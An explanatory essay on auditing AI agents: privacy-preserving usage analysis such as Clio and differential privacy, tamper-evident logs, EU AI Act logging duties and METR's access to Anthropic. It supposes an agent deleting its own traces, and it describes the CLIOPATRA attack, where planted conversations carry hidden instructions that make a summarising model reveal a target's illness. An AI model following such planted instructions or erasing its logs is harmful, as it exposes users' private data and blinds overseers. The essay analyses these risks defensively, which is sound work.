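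An outcome audit checks results directly. Each month, the shop could telephone the customers from 200 randomly chosen closed conversations and compare what they received with what the policy owed them. Splitting conversations or prompting customers to type "thanks" would not improve those outcomes. But audits are slow and expensive, and a sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. Four wrong outcomes would suggest an error rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. Customers who gave up on the shop may not answer the telephone, which would make the agent look better than it is. The shop would still need cheaper metrics to notice changes from week to week, and could use the audits to decide which of those metrics to keep trusting.

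## Measuring use without exposing users

To find out why the refund agent paid a forbidden refund, someone usually has to read what the customer wrote. Customers explain late claims by mentioning illnesses, debts and deaths in the family, and the agent may have paid because of one of those details. A weekly count of refunds wouldn't expose any customer's details, but it wouldn't explain the payment.

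The records that best explain behaviour tend to contain private information, while less detailed records hide rare harms. Suppose a shop's AI agent tells 12 deaf customers a month that they must phone to get a refund. If the shop's reports leave out any group with fewer than 50 conversations, nobody will notice. Lowering the minimum to 10 would reveal the problem, but would also circulate a description of 12 people, some of whom a colleague or neighbour might recognise. Removing names isn't enough to protect them, because a few details such as age, town and purchase can identify someone.

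### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) was the first detailed public design for finding patterns in conversations that analysts never read. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar answers into clusters using an embedding model and the standard k-means algorithm. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.

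Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any summary that could identify a person or small group. Anthropic estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations, the refund agent's monthly traffic, cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the privacy steps by applying the scoring model to a sample of 5,000 conversations. It flagged private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The scoring model was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples. But if clusters averaged 100 conversations, the size Anthropic assumed in its cost estimate, the sample would produce only 50 clusters. Finding no private information in 50 cluster summaries is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent.

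They also tested accuracy on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, each written to fit a known topic. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it got 84 per cent right across 18 categories. Claude's tendency to avoid such material probably explains part of the drop, and may also have made the test conversations worse.

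Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what users intend. A request to imitate a bank's fraud warning could come from a criminal or from someone training bank staff, and Clio has no record of what the person did next. Clio also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off some of the privacy protections it uses in research. Safety runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts. One run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be a coordinated spam operation.

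### Research on conversations nobody can read

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the aggregated results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people were delegating consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

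The privacy rules made mistakes harder to catch. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

The wording of a question can produce false findings. If a question asks what the assistant did wrong, the model will name a fault in every conversation, however small, unless it can answer "nothing". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) therefore warns against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but can be assigned to only one cluster. The 2024 accuracy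 figures also apply only to topics, since the original paper didn't validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. An organisation could use clusters to find an unexpected problem, then count it with a fixed classifier and correct for the classifier's errors.

### An attack on the minimum cluster size

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. The group had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will also hide more small groups.

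A determined attacker might do better by adding conversations to the data. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and plants similar conversations that contain hidden instructions. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49. The cluster then appears only if the target's conversation joins it, and the hidden instructions prompt the summarising model to include the target's illness. The attack extracted the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, and when it produced an answer, that answer was almost always right. It worked less often on larger datasets.

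Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations. An attacker would need to plant about 19,600 to get an average of 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. Anthropic also publishes the sampling dates only after the study.

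Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic's threat model includes outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who write malicious questions, but not someone who uses a researcher's knowledge to plant conversations. Random sampling would still protect most individuals, but it would do less for users of a small service that analyses all its traffic, as the refund shop might.

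### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever else they know. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

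A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular conversation is in the data can be at most 52.5 per cent sure after seeing the result, even if they know every other conversation. At ε = 1, the limit is 73 per cent.

One conversation can change the number of refund disputes by at most 1, so the shop adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise is within about 3/ε of zero 95 per cent of the time.

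| True number of conversations | Published 95% of the time at ε = 1 | Published 95% of the time at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 to 23 | −10 to 50 |
| 20,000 | 19,997 to 20,003 | 19,970 to 20,030 |

The noise doesn't grow with the count, so at ε = 0.1 an error of 30 is 150 per cent of the small category but 0.15 per cent of the large one. The shop's 40 forbidden refunds would appear as anything from 10 to 70, or 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of the 2,000 forbidden requests, which is too wide a range for checking a target of 1 per cent. The shop should therefore keep the exact count for its own use, with restricted access, and add noise to what it publishes.

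Each further release weakens the privacy protection. If the shop published the same count ten times, with fresh noise at ε = 0.1 each time, a reader could average away much of the noise, and the total ε would be 1. The ε values for counts of non-overlapping categories don't add up this way, because each conversation affects only one count. The noise needed also depends on whether the shop is protecting conversations or customers. If one customer can have up to five conversations, hiding that customer's presence takes five times as much noise as hiding a single conversation.

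### Thresholds and guarantees in practice

Many published figures rely on minimum group sizes instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used models to sort about 1.1 million messages into fixed categories without anyone reading them. For a separate analysis of users' jobs, the researchers' data partner released figures only for groups of at least 100 people. A group of 99 anaesthesiologists would go into a broader group such as "medical professionals" or into a suppressed category.

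This threshold stops casual identification and leaves larger totals exact. But if the category appeared, a reader who already knew of 99 anaesthesiologists in the data would learn that there was at least one more. Readers can also work out some hidden values by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic, 70 per cent of a cluster of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29 per cent have medium, so the one hidden conversation must be "high".

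Urania, a research system from Google, replaces Clio's main steps with differentially private ones. It adds noise to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum, so one more conversation no longer determines whether the cluster appears. The model that writes the summaries is given only keywords from a list of about 200, chosen by noisy counts, and never the conversations. A planted instruction could therefore influence which keywords are chosen, but the summary couldn't reveal a customer's illness unless the illness was itself a keyword. These protections also make the results less detailed. The shop's 12 deaf customers would probably go unmentioned, because hiding what a few people wrote also hides anything that happened to only a few people.

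Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee mathematically, whereas Clio's protection depends on models following instructions. But the guarantee covers only what the system releases, and whoever runs it still handles the raw conversations. Google addressed this in a system deployed for Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that when users opt in, their phones encrypt some transcripts before uploading them. Only approved programs running in secure hardware can decrypt the transcripts. A language model in that hardware sorts them by topic, and only totals with added noise leave it, with ε = 1 for each user. Outsiders can inspect the code, but the hardware has known weaknesses.

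OpenAI now adds differentially private noise to the ChatGPT usage figures it publishes as Signals. Figures for small groups would be uncertain even without the noise because, according to OpenAI's guide to the data, every series comes from the same 100,000 messages a month. If a small US state supplied 200 of those messages and 5 per cent were about health, sampling error alone would be about 3 percentage points either way.

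### Who is missing from the data

None of these methods can measure conversations that never enter the data. Clio's published results leave out business customers, and Anthropic also excludes some organisations whose agreements forbid it from keeping their data. Chatterji and colleagues left out business plans, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training or weren't logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Leaving out banned accounts would probably make misuse look rarer than it is.

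Other use is invisible to the provider. A company can run a model on its own machines, and anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without sending records to its developer. When staff use personal accounts for work, their employer's logs don't record it, and the provider counts them as consumers. A company that instruments its own system may still have no text to examine, because OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content by default.

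A provider may lack context even for the traffic it handles. In its February study of agents, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface but couldn't link them into sessions or tell whether an agent's financial trades were real. Claude classified 73 per cent of the calls as involving a person. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, outside the records, so the limit applies only to involvement that the calls could show.

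### Reporting a range

How far missing groups distort a rate depends on their size and on how much they differ from the groups in the data. If *c* is the share of use that the data cover:

true rate = c × (rate in the data) + (1 − c) × (rate in the missing use)

Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were for work (716 million of 2,627 million a day). If business plans carried 10 per cent as many messages as consumer plans, and 95 per cent of those were for work, the share for ChatGPT as a whole would be 33 per cent. The published figure is a fair estimate for consumer plans, but it would be wrong to quote it for all of ChatGPT.

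Usually nobody knows the rate in the missing group, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. Suppose 30 per cent of the refund agent's customers refuse to let the shop analyse their conversations. In the other 70,000 conversations, staff find 420 misstatements of policy, or 0.6 per cent. If the 30,000 missing conversations contained none, the overall rate would be 0.42 per cent, and if every one contained a misstatement, it would be 30.4 per cent. The overall rate must lie between those two figures, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

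The shop can narrow the range by stating an assumption. If the rate in the missing conversations is between half and three times the rate in the others, the overall rate is between 0.51 and 0.96 per cent. Reading more of the available conversations would not narrow the range further, because the uncertainty comes from the conversations the shop cannot read.

The shop can use its complaints and payment records, which cover all its customers and include any records the law requires it to keep. If both groups complain equally often about wrong information, the shop has some reason to lower the highest rate it assumes for the missing customers from three times the observed rate to one and a half times, which would bring the top of the range down to 0.69 per cent. It could also ask a random sample of the missing customers for permission to read one conversation each, although those who agree may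 differ from those who refuse again.

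## Making records complete, tamper-evident and open to outside checks

People outside the shop who read its figures have to trust the records behind them. Suppose an auditor asks for every refund above £200, the refund agent's limit. An employee might have changed a £250 refund to £150 in the log, or deleted the record. Or the harness might have logged the £150 that the model requested, while a faulty refund tool paid out £250. In this last case, the log is complete and unaltered, but the recorded amount is wrong.

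Cryptography can reveal that a record was altered and help reveal that one was deleted, but it can't detect a false amount entered in the original record, because it protects false records just as well as true ones.

### Hash chains

The hashes that the shop used earlier to compare policy texts can also reveal an altered record. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. Storing each record's hash beside it gives little protection, though, because someone who edits the record can replace the hash too.

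A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the records before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

h₁ = H(record 1), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ record 2), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ record 3), and so on

If the employee edits record 2, h₂ no longer matches it. Replacing h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and so on to the end of the chain. But an employee who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, which takes well under a second for a month's 8,000 refunds.

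The chain therefore only works if somebody else holds a recent hash. Suppose the shop sends the latest one to its auditor every hour. The employee could still rewrite refunds made since the last hash was sent, but couldn't change older ones without being detected. A month of these hashes takes up 23 kilobytes and contains no readable customer data.

### Merkle trees

Checking one refund against a chain is slow because the auditor needs data from every later record. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs far less. Suppose the shop has eight records. It hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. It repeats this to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and once more to get a single hash called the root, which it sends to the auditor.

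To prove later that record 3 is in the tree, the shop supplies the record and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash record 3, join the result with h₄ and hash the pair to get h₃₄.
2. Join h₁₂ with h₃₄ and hash the pair to get h₁₂₃₄.
3. Join h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈, hash the pair and compare the result with the root received earlier.

If anyone has changed record 3, the two roots will differ.

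Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A payment company that served 125 shops like this one would handle about a million refunds a month. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the company would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that any one refund is in the tree. With a chain, proving the same for the first refund would take a hash for each later refund, or about 32 megabytes.

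The auditor sees only the refund in question, but might guess the contents of other records. If a record contains just an order number and an amount, a program can hash every plausible combination and look for a match among the hashes in the proof. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it.

A similar proof shows that this month's tree still contains all of last month's records in the same order. Browser makers rely on these trees to monitor the certificates that identify websites. A dishonest operator could keep two trees and send different roots to different auditors, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive.

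### Finding the records that are missing

A Merkle proof cannot reveal a refund that never entered the tree, but sequence numbers can help. The payment service recorded the £40 kettle refund as entry 90417 in its ledger. If the log contains entries 90417 and 90419 but not 90418, either a record is missing or a payment failed after the service had given it a number. The service should log failed payments too, so that staff don't waste time investigating harmless gaps.

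The payment service has to assign the sequence numbers. If the logging software numbers only the records it stores, the sequence will have no gaps however many records it loses. Numbering also can't show that the last few records are missing, because no later number follows them. The payment service can solve this by reporting its latest number every hour, even if it has made no payments.

An organisation that stores only a sample of its traces will have gaps almost everywhere in its records. It can keep a number and a hash for each discarded trace to distinguish deliberate gaps from losses. At 40 bytes per trace, this would take 4 megabytes for 100,000 discarded traces.

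None of this detects payments that bypass the numbered system, such as store credit issued through another tool. Finding them requires a second source, such as the shop's bank statements or stock records. Customers could also check that their own refunds are in the tree, but a customer who received a forbidden refund has little reason to look.

### Who keeps the log

These checks work better if nobody who might want to change a record controls every copy. The team that runs the refund agent could send its records to a separate machine where the team can add entries but not edit or delete them. Another department or an outside company would hold that machine's passwords. People in both places would then have to cooperate to hide a forbidden refund.

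The agent should not control the log either. If it can run commands on the machine that stores its traces, it could delete them, deliberately or while clearing disk space.

Separate custody protects a record only after it arrives. The operator could still alter the recorder so it never sends certain records. Hardware attestation addresses this by giving outsiders evidence of which program is running. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number. A security chip in the server signs that number together with a hash of the recorder program, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a reviewed version. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

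The auditor has to trust that the manufacturer protected the key, that the chip has no exploitable flaws and that the reviewer found any faults in the recorder. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000 and plugged in between the processor and its memory. The attack needs physical access to the server. The company under audit may well have that access, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest owner.

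### What cryptography cannot check

Suppose a recorder copies the 14-day refund window from a settings file while the harness is still supplying the old 30-day text. Every record would be wrong, even if the shop chained and numbered the records and ran the recorder on attested hardware. Only an independent measurement, such as the policy hashes, would reveal the error.

Facts about the computation are a narrow exception. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. The customer would no longer have to infer a substitution from changes in the output. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If prices rose in proportion, the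 1.59p kettle conversation would cost between £1.11 and £1.51. The proof would also establish only which model wrote "I have refunded £40", not whether the customer received the money.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but it is much less specific than these methods. Its four relevant articles apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit.

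Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, identifying substantial modifications and monitoring the systems in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform after sale.

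None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. The refund agent falls into neither group, so the shop would not have these duties even then. If the shop also used an AI system to choose whom to hire, it would have a deployer's duties for that system.

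Six months may be too short for some disputes. A rejected applicant who brought a case after eight months could find that the employer had lawfully deleted the logs.

### An unfinished standard

The technical standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to provide more detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. StandICT.eu lists a final draft, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry, refers to the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the form used for a published text.

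The European version matters more for the AI Act. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. DIN lists the European version as a final draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, developers will have less than six months with the final text before the first duties for high-risk systems apply.

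### A recorder with a fixed list of events

Vehicle regulators have been more precise about what must be recorded. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane while the driver remains available to take over. Every car with such a system must have a recorder that stores an entry whenever an event on a fixed list occurs.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
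|---|---|---|
| Events | Fixed list, including activation, deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring |
| Content of an entry | Type of event, reason where appropriate, date, time and software version | Mostly left to the developer |
| Tampering | Adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasure | No specific rule for logs |
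| Retention | Oldest entries overwritten when storage is full | At least six months |

Investigators can therefore expect any manufacturer's recorder to show whether the system was on before a crash and whether it had signalled the driver to take over. The recorder must also remain readable after a severe impact. The list does not include what the cameras captured, so investigators may not be able to tell from the entries why the system failed to brake.

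A fixed list is practical for a lane-keeping system because it has only a few states. The AI Act covers systems as different as exam graders and border-control tools, so no single list would work for all of them. It does set minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

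For other high-risk systems, developers largely decide which events are relevant, how much of each prompt and response to keep, and whether to use hash chains or separate custody. Two firms selling similar recruitment tools could therefore both reasonably claim to comply, even if only one kept enough records to explain why a candidate was rejected. Many companies are not ready to make these decisions. A 2026 Deloitte survey cited in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* found that 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21 per cent reported a mature way of governing them.

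Software suppliers are offering to fill the gap. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product in *Traccia*. It adds SHA-256 hashes to traces and matches them to articles of the AI Act. A hash can show that a trace has not changed since the product processed it, but a buyer still has to check whether the traces include the events that Article 12 covers.

### METR's access to Anthropic

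A company that will not publish its records can let an outside evaluator read them. Anthropic did this in 2026 so that METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included measures of each main stage of training, the computing power used, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

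METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

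Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The published index scores give the estimate of 1.9 some public support. But Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

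The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

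An evaluator inside a company can also miss records that the company does not show it. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR reached no conclusion on it. METR's independence has limits too. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

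A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's agreement adds little independent support for those conclusions, because METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

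A Merkle tree could allow redacted passages to be checked later without revealing them now. METR could hash each passage with a random value, build a tree from the hashes and publish its root. If there were 200 passages and Anthropic later released one, eight hashes (256 bytes) would prove that its wording had not changed since METR published the root. They would not prove that the passage was accurate or that METR had interpreted it correctly.

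A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other organisations that already evaluate the company's models or practices and says the company is in early talks with more. If one of them studied the same evidence and attributed 40 per cent of the acceleration to AI instead of 80, readers would learn how much the figure depends on the evaluator, even without seeing the evidence.
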